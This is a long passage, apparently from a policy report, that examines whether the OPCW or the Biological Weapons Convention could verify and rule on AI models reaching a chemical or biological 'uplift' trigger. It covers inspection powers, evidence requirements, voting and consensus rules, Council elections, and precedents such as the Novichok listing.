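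Most of the OPCW's information comes from the declarations states make each year about relevant chemicals and plants, and from the inspections that check them. For ordinary chemical plants, the Secretariat picks sites partly at random, gives at least 120 hours' notice and normally has 24 hours on site. Inspectors check that the plant matches its declaration and is not making the most restricted chemicals. They may see records only if they and the government agree that this would help. The annex caps these inspections at 20 a year for any one state, even one with thousands of plants. An AI developer makes no chemicals, so it has nothing to declare and the Secretariat would never select it for inspection.

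### Challenge inspections

A challenge inspection lets one state party demand a short-notice visit to any site on another's territory, declared or not. The requesting state has to name the site, the provision it thinks the other state has breached, and its reasons. The Director-General informs the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Executive Council can stop a request that is clearly outside the convention's scope.

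The inspected state must bring the inspectors to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours over where the boundary runs, but the state must let the inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival. They may stay for 84 hours, unless the state agrees to more, so the whole visit could be over in eight days.

Inside, the team works under "managed access", negotiating with the inspected state over what it may see. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the alleged breach. The state may also take account of constitutional limits on searches, which would matter at an American company's offices.

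No state has publicly requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well these rules would work in a real dispute. An uplift case would be a poor first test, because inspectors are allowed to investigate only possible non-compliance, and an uplift trigger can be met without any.

### Investigations after a chemical attack

The OPCW has stronger powers when somebody may have used a chemical weapon. If a state party asks for help after an attack, the Director-General must start an investigation within 24 hours and normally finish it within another 72. Inspectors may enter any area the attack could have affected, visit hospitals and refugee camps, interview victims and doctors, and collect samples of soil, blood or munitions. The Director-General may add outside specialists to the team.

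According to the International Peace Institute, whether the OPCW names a culprit depends on which article the request invokes. Under Article IX, inspectors examine whether a state party used the weapon. Under Article X, which covers help for victims, they do not have to identify anyone.

If investigators found that an attacker had planned the synthesis with a chatbot, the chat records would be more direct evidence of danger than any stand-in task. They still would not measure uplift, because nobody could be sure that the attacker would have failed without the chatbot. They would also come too late, since the halt was supposed to prevent the attack.

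### Raising a concern about biological weapons

The BWC's nearest equivalent to declarations is the annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, that governments send to the ISU. No inspector checks them. UNIDIR describes how King's College London and VERTIC, a group that works on treaty verification, tested these reports. The researchers mapped the steps from obtaining an agent to making it into a weapon, listed what an observer might notice at each step, and asked which measures would reveal it. They found practical gaps in the existing reports.

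The forms have no questions about AI models either. A government could propose adding some. According to CBW Events, delegations provisionally agreed in August 2026 on wording about changes to the forms and new voluntary measures.

A state with a specific worry can consult the other parties under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention. It may ask for a formal meeting of all the parties, as Cuba did in 1997 and Russia did in 2022. The article sets no deadline for an answer and gives nobody access to a site.

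The next step is a complaint to the Security Council under Article VI, and the complaint should include "all possible evidence". In an uplift case, the complaining state would therefore need evidence before anyone had investigated.

The UN Secretary-General can also investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks through the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The General Assembly established it in 1987, and it is separate from the BWC. UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes it as the only international means of investigating an alleged biological attack. Any UN member can request an investigation. According to PRIF (2026), a German peace research institute, the Secretary-General alone decides whether to launch one, so no permanent member of the Security Council can veto it.

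The mechanism relies on people and laboratories that governments nominate, and has no permanent investigators. In December 2025 the roster had 660 experts, 131 consultants and 97 laboratories, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026). Donors pay for training in skills such as collecting samples at a contaminated scene, and UNODA expected this money to be less predictable in 2026. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists three investigations under the current guidelines, in Mozambique, Azerbaijan and Syria, all of which concerned chemical weapons.

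The mechanism covers only alleged use of weapons, so the Secretary-General could not invoke it against a model that might help someone make a weapon in future. Parties to the halt could still recruit biologists from the mechanism's roster as individuals, for instance to judge whether a laboratory task was a good stand-in for weapons work.

### What an uplift case would need

The most important evidence is the model itself, with its safeguards off and the tools that real users would have. The ruling body would also need records of what the developer trained the model on, how its abilities changed between versions, and how it did on every relevant test, including unpublished ones. It would need testers who know how to get the best performance from a model, because a clumsy test can make a dangerous model look safe.

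The body might also have to run a new trial with volunteers. To judge whether the trial had tested the right thing, it would need sensitive information about weapons, such as the step at which people trying to make a particular agent most often fail. Governments that know this usually keep it secret.

| Evidence | Powers under the CWC | Powers concerning biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| The model with safeguards off | Challenge inspectors can enter the building, but the state may log off the computers | None |
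| Training and test records | Inspectors may read records relevant to their task, within the limits of managed access | None; a government may answer questions if it chooses |
| Expert testers | Outside experts can join a clarification group or an investigation of alleged use | A roster of experts, for alleged use only |
| Trials with volunteers | None | None |
| Sensitive threat information | Rules to protect it, but no right to demand a government's intelligence | None |

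Even the first two rows overstate what the OPCW could do, because they assume a challenge inspection. Halt parties would have to write their own rules on access. Article IX of the chemical convention leaves room for this by preserving states' right to agree on inspections "or any other procedures among themselves" to clarify doubts about compliance.

### Whether inspectors would make the OPCW a better judge

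People who favour the OPCW for this job often point out that it has inspectors and the BWC does not. The argument has some merit because OPCW inspectors regularly enter plants whose owners have trade secrets, work while government officials watch, and write reports that a hostile government may challenge in detail. An organisation with this experience might get more cooperation from an AI company than a new one would.

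But the inspectors' skills and powers concern physical things. If they find a nerve agent in a soil sample, they know that someone had it. In a data centre they would see rows of servers, which look the same whatever the model running on them can do. To find out what it can do, they would have to run it, and the Verification Annex forbids them to operate a facility. They can only ask its staff to carry out an operation, and the staff have to comply "to the extent possible". The inspected state may also turn away equipment, possibly including testing software, that is not on a list approved by the Conference.

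The procedure fits software poorly, as the rules for securing a site show. While the two sides argue about access, inspectors record the vehicles leaving, because moving a stock of chemicals usually takes a truck. But the rules exempt people leaving the site from inspection. A developer could hide its most capable model by sending it over the internet or having someone carry it out on a drive, then show the inspectors a weaker version.

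Time would also be short. Eighty-four hours might be enough for automated tests if the developer cooperated, but the Hong trial took eight weeks.

The power to inspect therefore does little to make the OPCW a better judge of uplift, and the BWC's lack of inspectors is less of a handicap than it might seem. The OPCW's long experience with disputed evidence is a more useful advantage.

### OPCW practices that could carry over

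When OPCW inspectors send samples off-site, at least two designated laboratories certified by the Director-General must analyse them. The AI equivalent would be a list of approved testing teams, perhaps including METR and Britain's AISI, with two of them testing each model separately. Two laboratories analysing the same chemical sample should find the same molecule, but two uplift trials of the same model could produce ratios of 1.4 and 2.3 without either team making a mistake, because they recruited different novices. The halt agreement would need a rule for combining such results.

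To earn and keep its designation, a laboratory has to do well in proficiency tests, in which it identifies the relevant chemicals in samples sent by the organisers. Biology laboratories have begun similar exercises. According to UNODA, the Robert Koch Institute in Germany runs quality exercises for them and planned to ship toxin samples in June 2026 and bacterial and viral samples in November.

An organiser could test AI evaluators by giving them a model with a hidden ability. For instance, the model could be trained on an invented laboratory method that it describes only when testers ask in the right way. Teams that missed the ability would fail. But this would test only how well they find abilities, not how well they measure uplift, because nobody knows how to prepare a model with a known amount of uplift the way a chemist can prepare a sample with a known amount of a chemical.

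The practice of splitting samples would carry over more easily. An inspected state may keep part of every sample or take a duplicate, so that it can check the result itself. Copies of a model are exact, so the developer and two testing teams could all use the same version and the same questions. Any of them could then rerun an automated test, but they couldn't rerun a human trial with the same people, who would no longer be novices after eight weeks in a laboratory.

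Chain of custody is a record of who has held a sample at every stage, which makes it hard to claim that someone swapped or contaminated it. For a model, testers could compute a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and check it before each test. This would be more reliable than a seal on a bottle. It would show that the file hadn't changed since the first check, but not that the developer had handed over its most capable version. Theft of a model could also do more damage than theft of a sample, since the thief could copy it without limit.

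The OPCW's confidentiality rules are the most detailed of these practices. Governments can designate information as confidential, and staff may see it only if they need it for their work. Staff also sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the Director-General can waive their legal immunity after a serious breach. An AI developer would probably want stronger terms, because the OPCW accepts no liability for leaks by its staff. If an employee leaked a model that had cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, the developer could not recover the loss from the OPCW.

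The rules also deal mainly with secrets that belong to a state or a company. A transcript in which a model correctly explains how to make a virus more dangerous is a hazard whoever reads it, and the final report of a challenge inspection goes to all 193 states parties. The convention partly addresses this by keeping the detailed evidence in an appendix that stays with the Secretariat. A ruling body could likewise publish the scores and the method, and let a few vetted experts from each side read the transcripts. Other governments would have to take part of the finding on trust.

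### Why the biological convention has no inspections

The BWC nearly acquired inspections of its own. From 1995, its parties negotiated a protocol, a legally binding addition to the treaty. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. It would have required declarations of relevant facilities, visits to them, and investigations on demand. The protocol was also meant to include a procedure for investigating alleged attacks (United Nations, 2004).

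On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator Donald Mahley told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol "even with changes". His speech, in USINFO's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001), argues that the protocol wrongly copied the chemical convention. A limited number of plants make the key ingredients of chemical weapons, and they need recognisable equipment to handle toxic and corrosive materials. States can list these plants, inspectors can visit them regularly, and a plant missing from the list is suspicious for that reason alone.

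Almost any sizable biological facility, by contrast, could switch to weapons work. Mahley said the United States alone had thousands, if not tens of thousands, of relevant sites, and that they kept changing. Inspectors would visit a nearly random sample, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. He added that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

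Mahley also objected that visits could harm innocent sites. A visit might expose trade secrets or details of the American biodefence programme. A company could use the protocol's safeguards to hide sensitive equipment, but hiding it might attract suspicion, and a competitor could exploit this by making false accusations.

Critics mostly replied that walking away was worse. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Matt Robson, said in Scoop's *US biological weapons stand a serious setback* (2001) that strengthening the ban required collective action. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* urged the negotiators to continue under their 1994 mandate, which had no time limit. The Acronym Institute, a disarmament group, reported that some people saw the speech as "shutting the door" on a protocol. Others thought the talks would have failed even with American support, because some states were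 refusing to agree to a text until their demands were met.

These replies do not answer Mahley's claim that inspectors would find nothing useful. A better answer is that even incomplete inspections can help. A government with a secret programme would have to keep its declarations, its records and its scientists' answers consistent for as long as inspectors might visit, and it could make a mistake in any of them.

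Only part of Mahley's case applies to frontier AI. Few companies can train the most capable models, and they need large data centres, so a list of sites would be closer to the list of chemical plants than to a list of biology laboratories. His point about secrecy applies even more strongly to AI, because a developer's methods are extremely valuable to its rivals. A company that logged off its computers before inspectors came in would be following the managed-access rules, but it would look as though it had something to hide.

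### The American proposal for AI verification

The United States opposed verification machinery for the BWC for more than two decades. But on 23 September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) transcribes the passage and reports that neither the White House nor the State Department published a plan. NTI described the president's attention to biological weapons as "welcome and timely". Commentators including Fluegel (2025), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, suggested how AI might help.

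American officials said more at an event in Geneva on 15 December 2025. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, said AI could strengthen the treaty's implementation and "possibly support eventual verification measures". His examples included helping governments with their annual reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and screening DNA orders. When he turned to verification at the end of his speech, he called for "new thinking" and did not mention AI. According to The Trench, the officials sidestepped questions about how anyone would make sure such a system worked.

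The idea seems to have made little progress. The United States submitted no working paper on it to the December 2025 talks, and the daily reports by CBW Events on the August 2026 session mention no American AI system. They do record that the United States raised questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. By the end of that week, delegations had provisionally agreed on most of the subjects that a future group on verification might discuss.

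### Using AI to verify a treaty, and verifying AI

The American proposal would use AI to check whether states were complying with the Biological Weapons Convention. It would not check AI models. People may call both "AI verification", but checking states and checking models require different powers.

The OPCW has a legal basis for using AI in its checks, because Article VIII requires it to consider using advances in science and technology for verification. Its AI working group suggested using software to look for inconsistencies in large data sets and to analyse satellite images before a mission. For biology, UNIDIR describes research in Hamburg on an AI system that detects when bacteria in an industrial process differ from the expected strain, which could mean that someone has substituted a harmful one. All this work uses AI to examine a document, a site or a fermentation tank. In an uplift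 case, investigators would need to examine the AI model itself, which neither convention requires a state to hand over.

When governments call for verification to be updated, they do not always make clear whether they mean new tools for inspectors or new things for them to inspect. In autumn 2026, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office called for states to update the OPCW's verification "in light of technological developments", which could mean either.

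A body that ruled on uplift might also use AI, for example to grade thousands of test answers. It would then have to check the grading model for errors, and it could hardly use one made by the developer under review or by a rival.

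## Voting in the OPCW and consensus in the Biological Weapons Convention

After testers gather evidence on a model, governments have to decide what it means. OPCW members can settle this by vote, even if some of them object. BWC members work by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, although their written rules seem to allow a vote as a last resort. When the evidence is as uncertain as it was in the Hong trial, the decision rule could easily determine the result.

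### How the OPCW votes

The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Executive Council* (1997) require two thirds of all Council members, or 28 of 41, to approve a decision on a matter of substance, however many attend. Any 14 members can therefore defeat such a proposal by voting no, abstaining or staying away. Questions of procedure need only 21 votes, but if members disagree about whether a question is procedural, it is treated as a matter of substance unless 28 of them decide otherwise.

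Stopping a challenge inspection is harder. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, three quarters of all Council members, or 31, must vote to stop it within 12 hours of the request. The inspection therefore goes ahead if 11 members don't vote.

The Conference of the States Parties first seeks consensus. If it cannot reach one, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article VIII* requires the chair to delay the vote for 24 hours and seek agreement in that time. If that fails, a two-thirds majority of members "present and voting" can decide. The OPCW's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference of the States Parties* (2013) exclude abstentions from this count, so a decision needs two thirds of the combined yes and no votes.

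If the Council voted on whether a model had reached an uplift trigger and the result was 27 yes, 4 no and 10 abstentions, the proposal would fail by one vote. In the Conference, the same proportions would give about 127 yes, 19 no and 47 abstentions. The proposal would pass easily there, because abstentions do not count and 98 of the remaining 146 votes would be enough. In a body that needs consensus, any one of the objectors would block it.

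If a government has doubts but keeps quiet, its silence therefore works like a no vote in the Council, has no effect in the Conference, and helps the proposal pass under consensus. Many governments would probably be in this position in an uplift case, because few have experts who can judge a trial.

FDD (2020), an American think tank critical of Russia, reports that abstentions have sometimes delayed Council decisions until later meetings, and that Russia and its partners have resisted even budgets and agendas. When the Council cannot pass something, it returns to it later or sends it to the Conference for a vote, according to FDD (2021). The supporters of the 27-vote proposal could therefore try again in the larger Conference and expect to win.

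Both bodies prefer not to vote. The OPCW's *Executive Council* page describes consensus as the council's general practice. But that practice has weakened since 2018, when Russia and a small group of other states began to block consensus, as FDD (2024) recounts. In November 2018, members had to vote on the organisation's budget for the first time, The Moscow Times (2018) reported. At a separate review conference on 21 November, Kalamanov, head of the Russian delegation, called for changes to how OPCW conferences make decisions, according to TASS.

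### What the biological convention's rules allow

Biological Weapons Convention review conferences decide by consensus in practice, but this seems to be a custom rather than a strict legal requirement. Under Rule 28 of an earlier edition of the convention's *Rules of Procedure of the Conference*, delegates should not vote on substantive matters until they have exhausted all efforts to agree. If someone still wants a vote, the president must defer it for 48 hours and keep seeking agreement. If there is still none, two thirds of the states voting yes or no can decide, provided that they include a majority of all the states taking part in the conference.

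If 140 states took part and split in the same proportions as before, 92 would vote yes, 14 no and 34 would abstain. The proposal would pass, because 92 is 87% of the votes cast and above the 71 needed for a majority of participants. The Ninth Review Conference had its own edition of the rules, the UN's *Draft rules of procedure of the 9th Review Conference* (2022), so a government planning to call a vote in 2027 would first have to check that the clause was still in force. An opponent could also argue that delegates had not yet exhausted all efforts to agree.

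States have passed up obvious chances to vote. At the Fifth Review Conference in 2001, the United States proposed at the last minute to end the group that had been negotiating the inspection protocol. According to NTI, the other delegations rejected the idea and the conference lost its consensus on a final declaration. The chairman then suspended the meeting for a year. Pearson and Sims (2002) quote the official record, in which the conference decided "by consensus" to adjourn, although a simple majority would probably have been enough for a procedural decision.

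When the conference resumed in 2002, its chairman, Tibor Toth, proposed a series of annual meetings that would reach any conclusions only by consensus, according to the Arms Control Association. Twenty years later, Iran had long opposed a scientific body that had support from every regional group, the Association's *BWC Review Conference Dispatch* reported. Other states did not outvote Iran either, but agreed to negotiate the body in the BWC Working Group, where Iran has a veto.

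The Biological Weapons Convention probably relies on consensus for practical reasons. A review conference has no inspectors and only four permanent staff, so it depends on governments to carry out most of its decisions at home. A state that lost a vote could decline to do so. The treaty's main strength is that nearly every state accepts the ban, and a majority that drove out Russia or the United States in a dispute over how to support the ban would weaken it. Every large state can also imagine being outvoted in the future.

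The proposed inspection protocol could have loosened the BWC's reliance on consensus, but it was never adopted. A draft by the BWC Ad Hoc Group would have created an organisation whose conference, much like the OPCW's, decided procedural questions by simple majority and sought consensus on substantive ones only "as far as possible".

The BWC Working Group generally follows the review conference's rules, but the mandate quoted in the BWC Working Group draft requires it to conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. A single state's objection on 11 December 2026 would therefore block the report's adoption.

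That would not necessarily end the science mechanism. A government could put the same text to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 and, if Rule 28 still applied, ask for a vote. The possibility of a vote is why the dispute over the words "by consensus" in the draft seems to matter. If the text requires consensus to renew the mechanism, one state could end it in 2032, whereas without those words states might be able to renew it by a vote.

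| Body | What it takes to decide | What it takes to block | Effect of an abstention | Wait before a vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Council, on substance | 28 of 41 | 14 members who do not vote yes | Same as a no | None |
| Executive Council, to stop a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 | 11 members who do not vote yes | Same as a no | None; 12 hours to decide |
| OPCW Conference | Two thirds of yes and no votes | More than one no for every two yes votes | None | 24 hours |
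| BWC review conference, under Rule 28 | Two thirds of yes and no votes, including a majority of participants | As above, or too few yes votes | Can keep the yes votes below a majority of participants | 48 hours |
| BWC Working Group | No objection | One state | Helps the proposal | Does not vote |

### Seats for regions and for chemical industries

No state has a permanent seat on the Executive Council, and each region chooses its own candidates. Sixteen seats usually go to states with large chemical industries: five to Western European and other states, four to Asia, three each to Africa and Latin America, and one to Eastern Europe.

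This has usually kept the big AI powers on the Council. In 2024–25 its members included the United States, China, Britain and France, but not the United Arab Emirates. These four hold their seats partly because of their chemical industries, and a state that led the world in AI but made few chemicals would have no such claim to one.

Members could try to add AI to the criteria for Council seats. Article VIII lets the Conference review the Council's composition if a majority of the Council asks, but only after members have fully implemented the articles on destroying chemical weapons and the plants that made them. Opponents have a good argument that this has not happened yet, because weapons were newly found in Syria. The review would also have to follow the treaty's existing principles of geography, chemical industry, and "political and security interests". AI could fit under the last of these,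 but only on a loose reading.

### The election of November 2026

Regional groups normally agree on their candidates, and the Conference approves them without a vote. If a group cannot agree, all OPCW members fill the disputed seats by secret ballot, and a candidate needs a simple majority.

On 24 November 2026, three states competed for two Eastern European seats on the OPCW's Executive Council. Poland received 117 votes, Estonia 111 and Russia 46, according to TASS (2026). Russia had lost its seat in 2023 with 65 votes, one short of the number required, and failed to regain it in 2024 and 2025.

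Ukraine's foreign minister, Andriy Sybiha, welcomed the result. Interfax-Ukraine quotes him as arguing that a state that systematically violates the convention cannot oversee how others carry it out. According to TASS (2026), Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with the same military and political interests would now hold more than a third of the Council, and his deputy warned that any member could now demand a vote to reject a regional nominee it disliked.

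More than a third of the Council's 41 seats means at least 14, the minimum needed to block a decision. If Tarabrin's count is right and the bloc votes together, it could stop the Council from ruling against an American model, but it would need up to 14 more votes to impose a ruling on a Chinese one.

Tarabrin also blamed an "unfair voting formula" that forced Russia's supporters to vote for its rivals. Since 2017, the OPCW has treated a ballot as invalid if it names fewer candidates than there are seats. South Africa, which said it did not mind who won, had objected to this practice at an earlier session. It could find no official decision that introduced the practice, called it "iniquitous" and asked for a written legal opinion.

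The complaint about the procedure is reasonable, but the practice did not cause Russia's defeat in 2026. If every valid ballot named two states, the 274 votes came from 137 ballots. Russia was on 46 of them, and the other 91 must have named both Poland and Estonia. Even if Russia's supporters had named nobody else, each of its rivals would have had 91 votes, more than the 69 needed. The practice might have mattered in 2023, because without the votes that Russia's supporters were forced to give its rivals, one of those rivals could have missed the majority too, and the Conference would have had to hold another ballot.

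### If a leading AI state were off the Council

Something similar could happen to a state that hosts major AI developers. Its region could pass it over, or fail to agree and leave the choice to the whole Conference. A member also loses its vote if it owes as much as its contributions for the previous two full years. The United States owed most of one year's contribution in autumn 2026. That is well below the limit, but a longer refusal to pay would reach it. In the Council, a member without a vote would presumably still count as one of the 41 members, so its missing vote would have the same effect as a vote against every proposal.

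A government without a seat on the Council can attend open meetings, and the Council can let it present its views. If the case concerns a doubt about compliance, the Council has to consult the state involved. But a government without a seat could not vote on a ruling that it would then have to enforce against one of its own companies.

Losing its vote would matter little to a government in a case about its own developer. It would have only one vote of 41, and a sensible halt agreement would require it to stand aside anyway. The loss would matter more in cases about its rivals, where it could otherwise have voted.

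The greater danger is that it would reject any ruling by a Council it did not sit on. Russia is an imperfect example. It complains loudly about its exclusion, but it had already rejected the OPCW's attribution work in 2018, five years before it lost its seat. Losing the election may only have hardened a position Russia already held.

Sybiha's argument does not carry over well to AI either. He objects to letting a state that breaks the convention judge others. A state whose developer has met an uplift trigger may not have broken any rules, so there would be no reason to keep it off the Council. It would only need to recuse itself when the Council considered that developer's model.

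### The case for consensus

The best reason to require consensus is that a halt needs the cooperation of the government being asked to impose it. If the United States rejected a ruling on an American model, 28 votes in The Hague would not shut the model down. If the United States and China had both agreed to the ruling, the developer could hardly dismiss it as a plot by its rivals, and American officials would find it awkward not to enforce it.

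Consensus also forces supporters to deal with objections that they could otherwise ignore. On the last day of the BWC Working Group's August 2026 session, Iran and the United States both asked for more time to consider a paragraph on confidence-building measures. According to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), delegations accepted a revised paragraph that afternoon. In an uplift case, the objector might be the one who had noticed that two of the "novices" had worked in a laboratory, and a majority that already had its 28 votes could ignore the point.

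Small states also have reason to like consensus, because it gives them a say they would rarely have in a vote between blocs. When decisions are made by vote, states have more reason to compete for seats on the Council. The dispute over Eastern Europe's seats would matter much less if the Council still decided nearly everything by consensus.

These are good arguments, especially for decisions that set the rules. They are much weaker for a ruling on a particular model, because the government with the most to lose can always block it. Consensus would therefore halt training only when the developer's own government wanted a halt, and that government could probably have stopped the training without any international body.

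Consensus is harder to reach in a larger group. Suppose each state has a 1% chance of objecting to a given ruling, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objects is about 15% among the BWC's 189 parties and about 89% among a dozen halt parties. If each state's chance of objecting were 5%, the dozen would all agree only a little more than half the time. Real governments do not object at random, but the comparison suggests that consensus is a plausible rule for a small group and a very poor one for either treaty's full membership.

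States can also keep much of what consensus protects by requiring unanimous agreement when they write the trigger and the voting rule, and then accepting majority rulings under them. A government outvoted later would have consented to that possibility when it joined, although it might still refuse to obey.

### Mistaken halts and missed ones

Majority voting has the opposite weakness from consensus, in that it could make a halt too easy to approve. The 2024–25 Council had 37 members besides the United States, China, Britain and France, and nearly all of them could have voted for a halt without stopping any frontier training of their own. Some might do so out of caution, and others to slow a friendly state's rival or in exchange for support on another issue.

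Governments would have some reason to hesitate before voting to halt a company's work, since their own companies and hospitals may want the next model and some of them depend on the United States for their defence. But a rule that lets 28 states with little at stake do this needs some protection against a mistaken or hostile majority. An obvious safeguard would be to bar governments from ruling that a model had reached the trigger unless a technical panel had first found so from the scientific evidence.

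The OPCW's record of decisions against Russian opposition is weak evidence of how it would treat an American model. Russia and its partners have delayed major decisions but failed to block them, as FDD notes, because a Western-led bloc has kept winning two thirds of the votes. The United States belonged to that bloc and usually helps to assemble the majority, but it might seek 13 other states to withhold their support if the model came from an American company.

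### How quickly each rule works

The Council is by far the fastest of these bodies. Any of its members can request a meeting, and the Director-General normally gives at least 72 hours' notice. Delegations should usually receive a proposal by the day before the meeting. If the evidence were ready, the Council could rule within about four days of a request. Before voting on a proposal that would cost the OPCW money, the Council would need a report from the Director-General on its financial effects.

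A special session of the Conference takes about a month to convene. One third of the members (65 states) must support the request, the Director-General then has 30 days to convene the session, and members get at least 21 days' notice. The BWC's states parties meet for only three days each year, unless they arrange a special conference or wait for a review conference.

Voting also settles matters, which consensus may never do. But a lost vote can cause delay, because the Council cannot reconsider a rejected proposal for four months unless 28 members agree. A proposal that failed with 27 votes would therefore need one more supporter to be reconsidered sooner. Developers now release models so quickly that four months is a long time to leave the question open.

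### Standing aside and protecting the hosts

The challenge-inspection procedure already excludes interested parties. Neither the state requesting an inspection nor the state to be inspected may take part in a decision to stop it. Parties to a halt could copy this rule, but they would have to lower the number of votes required when a member is excluded. If a ruling still needs 28 of 41 votes after the developer's government stands aside, that government's absence has the same effect as a vote against.

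Leaving the developer's government out of the total would fix this. A two-thirds majority of the remaining 40 members is 27 votes. If one of the ten abstaining states in the hypothetical vote had been the developer's government, the 27 yes votes would have been enough.

Host governments might want more protection than that, since any 27 states could still outvote their friends. Rule 28 of the BWC's rules of procedure requires two majorities at once, and a halt agreement could similarly require two thirds of all parties and a majority of those that host frontier training. If the hosts were the United States, China, Britain, France and the United Arab Emirates, a ruling would need three of the five. The United States, Britain and France could then supply the host majority for a ruling on a Chinese model without China's vote, or block a ruling on an American one. China would probably find that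 no better than the present Council. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto.

### Letting a panel's finding stand unless governments reject it

Halt parties could also have a technical panel make the finding, which would take effect unless a set majority of governments voted to reject it. The rule on challenge inspections works this way, and its drafters evidently wanted to stop a state from using its allies to avoid an inspection.

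Suppose a panel finds that a model has reached the trigger. In the Council, 27 members vote to reject the finding, 4 vote to keep it and 10 abstain. Whether the finding stands depends on the majority that the agreement requires.

| Votes needed to reject the finding | Result with 27 votes to reject | How many members can protect the finding by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (a simple majority of all members) | Finding falls | 21 |
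| 28 (two thirds) | Finding stands | 14 |
| 31 (three quarters) | Finding stands | 11 |
| 41 (everyone) | Finding stands | 1 |

The bottom row reverses consensus, so one determined rival could keep a halt in force, just as one host could prevent a halt under ordinary consensus. The three-quarters row follows the existing inspection rule, but that rule is a weaker precedent than it looks. A mistaken inspection wastes a few days and may expose some secrets, while a mistaken halt could cost a developer a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Also, the Council may stop an inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope.

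Limited grounds of this kind would be worth copying. Governments could reject a finding if the panel had tested the wrong version of the model, ignored the agreed method or included someone with an undeclared interest, but not because they disliked the consequences. Nobody can be sure of a government's motives, but having to name a fault in the panel's work would at least make a purely political vote more embarrassing.

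The voting rule also has to match the burden of proof. Suppose the agreement requires the developer to show that uplift is below the trigger, and the panel finds that the developer has not done so. If 28 governments must then vote to confirm the finding, 14 abstentions are enough to let training continue, and the burden moves back to the states that want a halt. A rule under which the finding stands by default avoids this. The same rule should apply to findings in the developer's favour, because otherwise governments could accept the panel's science only when it led to a halt.

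For a dozen halt parties, it seems a reasonable compromise to let a two-thirds vote reject the panel's finding, with the developer's government and the state that brought the case abstaining. Seven of the remaining ten states would have to vote against a finding to reject it, so four could protect it. Governments would still fight over the panel's members, probably harder than they fight over Council seats, because the panel would usually have the last word. Requiring consensus would make most sense for choosing those members. The parties could agree on a list of acceptable experts before any model was under review, when no government yet knew whether its own developer would be the first to face a ruling.

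## How the two regimes have decided disputed cases

Members of the two conventions have argued over who dropped sarin on a Syrian town, whether police may spray sedatives, and whether an American plane released insects over Cuba. They have never ruled on an AI model, so seven such disputes are the nearest evidence of how an uplift ruling might go. Laboratories could usually establish which chemical was present, and governments sometimes agreed to put a chemical on a list. But in these cases, no accused government admitted, while in power, that it had carried out an attack or broken a treaty.

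### Listing the Novichoks

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents the Soviet Union had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. Within six weeks, OPCW-approved laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical, but the OPCW did not name a culprit.

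The Novichoks were not on the CWC's schedules, the lists of chemicals that members must declare and open to inspection. The general purpose criterion already banned their use as weapons, but a government that held some had no specific duty to declare them. In October 2018 Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of these agents, and Russia responded with its own proposal. The Executive Council recommended the three countries' version but could not agree on the Russian one. Russia then objected, which sent the matter to the Conference. On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus, the Russian one in revised form. The changes, the first made to the schedules, took effect on 7 June 2020.

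The decision to list the Novichoks took 13 months, and every member accepted it. One reason is that the treaty has written guidelines for its most restricted list. Members ask whether anyone has developed or used the chemical as a weapon, whether it closely resembles chemicals already listed, and whether it has much peaceful use. This let them judge the chemicals without having to judge each other. Russia also got some of what it wanted, and the listing hardly restricted peaceful work because almost no one needs Novichoks for it.

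Writing an uplift trigger would be a similar task. Governments could trade one stand-in task or baseline for another without judging any country's developer. Ruling on a particular model would be much harder, because a frontier model has many peaceful uses and halting it would be expensive.

### Sedatives for police use

In October 2002 Russian forces ended a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre by pumping in an aerosol of fentanyl-type drugs. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all from the aerosol. The CWC lets states use some toxic chemicals for law enforcement, and members disagreed about whether this covers drugs that act on the central nervous system. Australia raised the question at the OPCW in 2014.

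The SAB advised that some people in a crowd breathe in much more of an aerosol than others, and that the dose that knocks a person out is too close to the dose that kills. By the 2018 review conference, the board considered the technical discussion exhausted. The Conference did not adopt its "understanding" that police may not use such aerosols until 1 December 2021, and it had to vote, with 85 in favour, 10 against and 33 abstentions. Russia still disputed the text's legal force.

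Good scientific advice had removed one objection, but opponents could still argue that a majority had no right to narrow an exception in the treaty. Similarly, even if a panel measured uplift perfectly, the developer's government could accept the figure and deny that anyone had the authority to act on it.

### Syria and the attacks on Ltamenah

On 24 and 30 March 2017, jets dropped sarin bombs on Ltamenah, a town in Syria's Hama province. On 25 March, a helicopter dropped a cylinder of chlorine through the roof of the town's hospital. The OPCW's fact-finding mission reported on the attacks about seven and 15 months later, but it had no power to say who was responsible. The Director-General created the Investigation and Identification Team to do that after the June 2018 vote.

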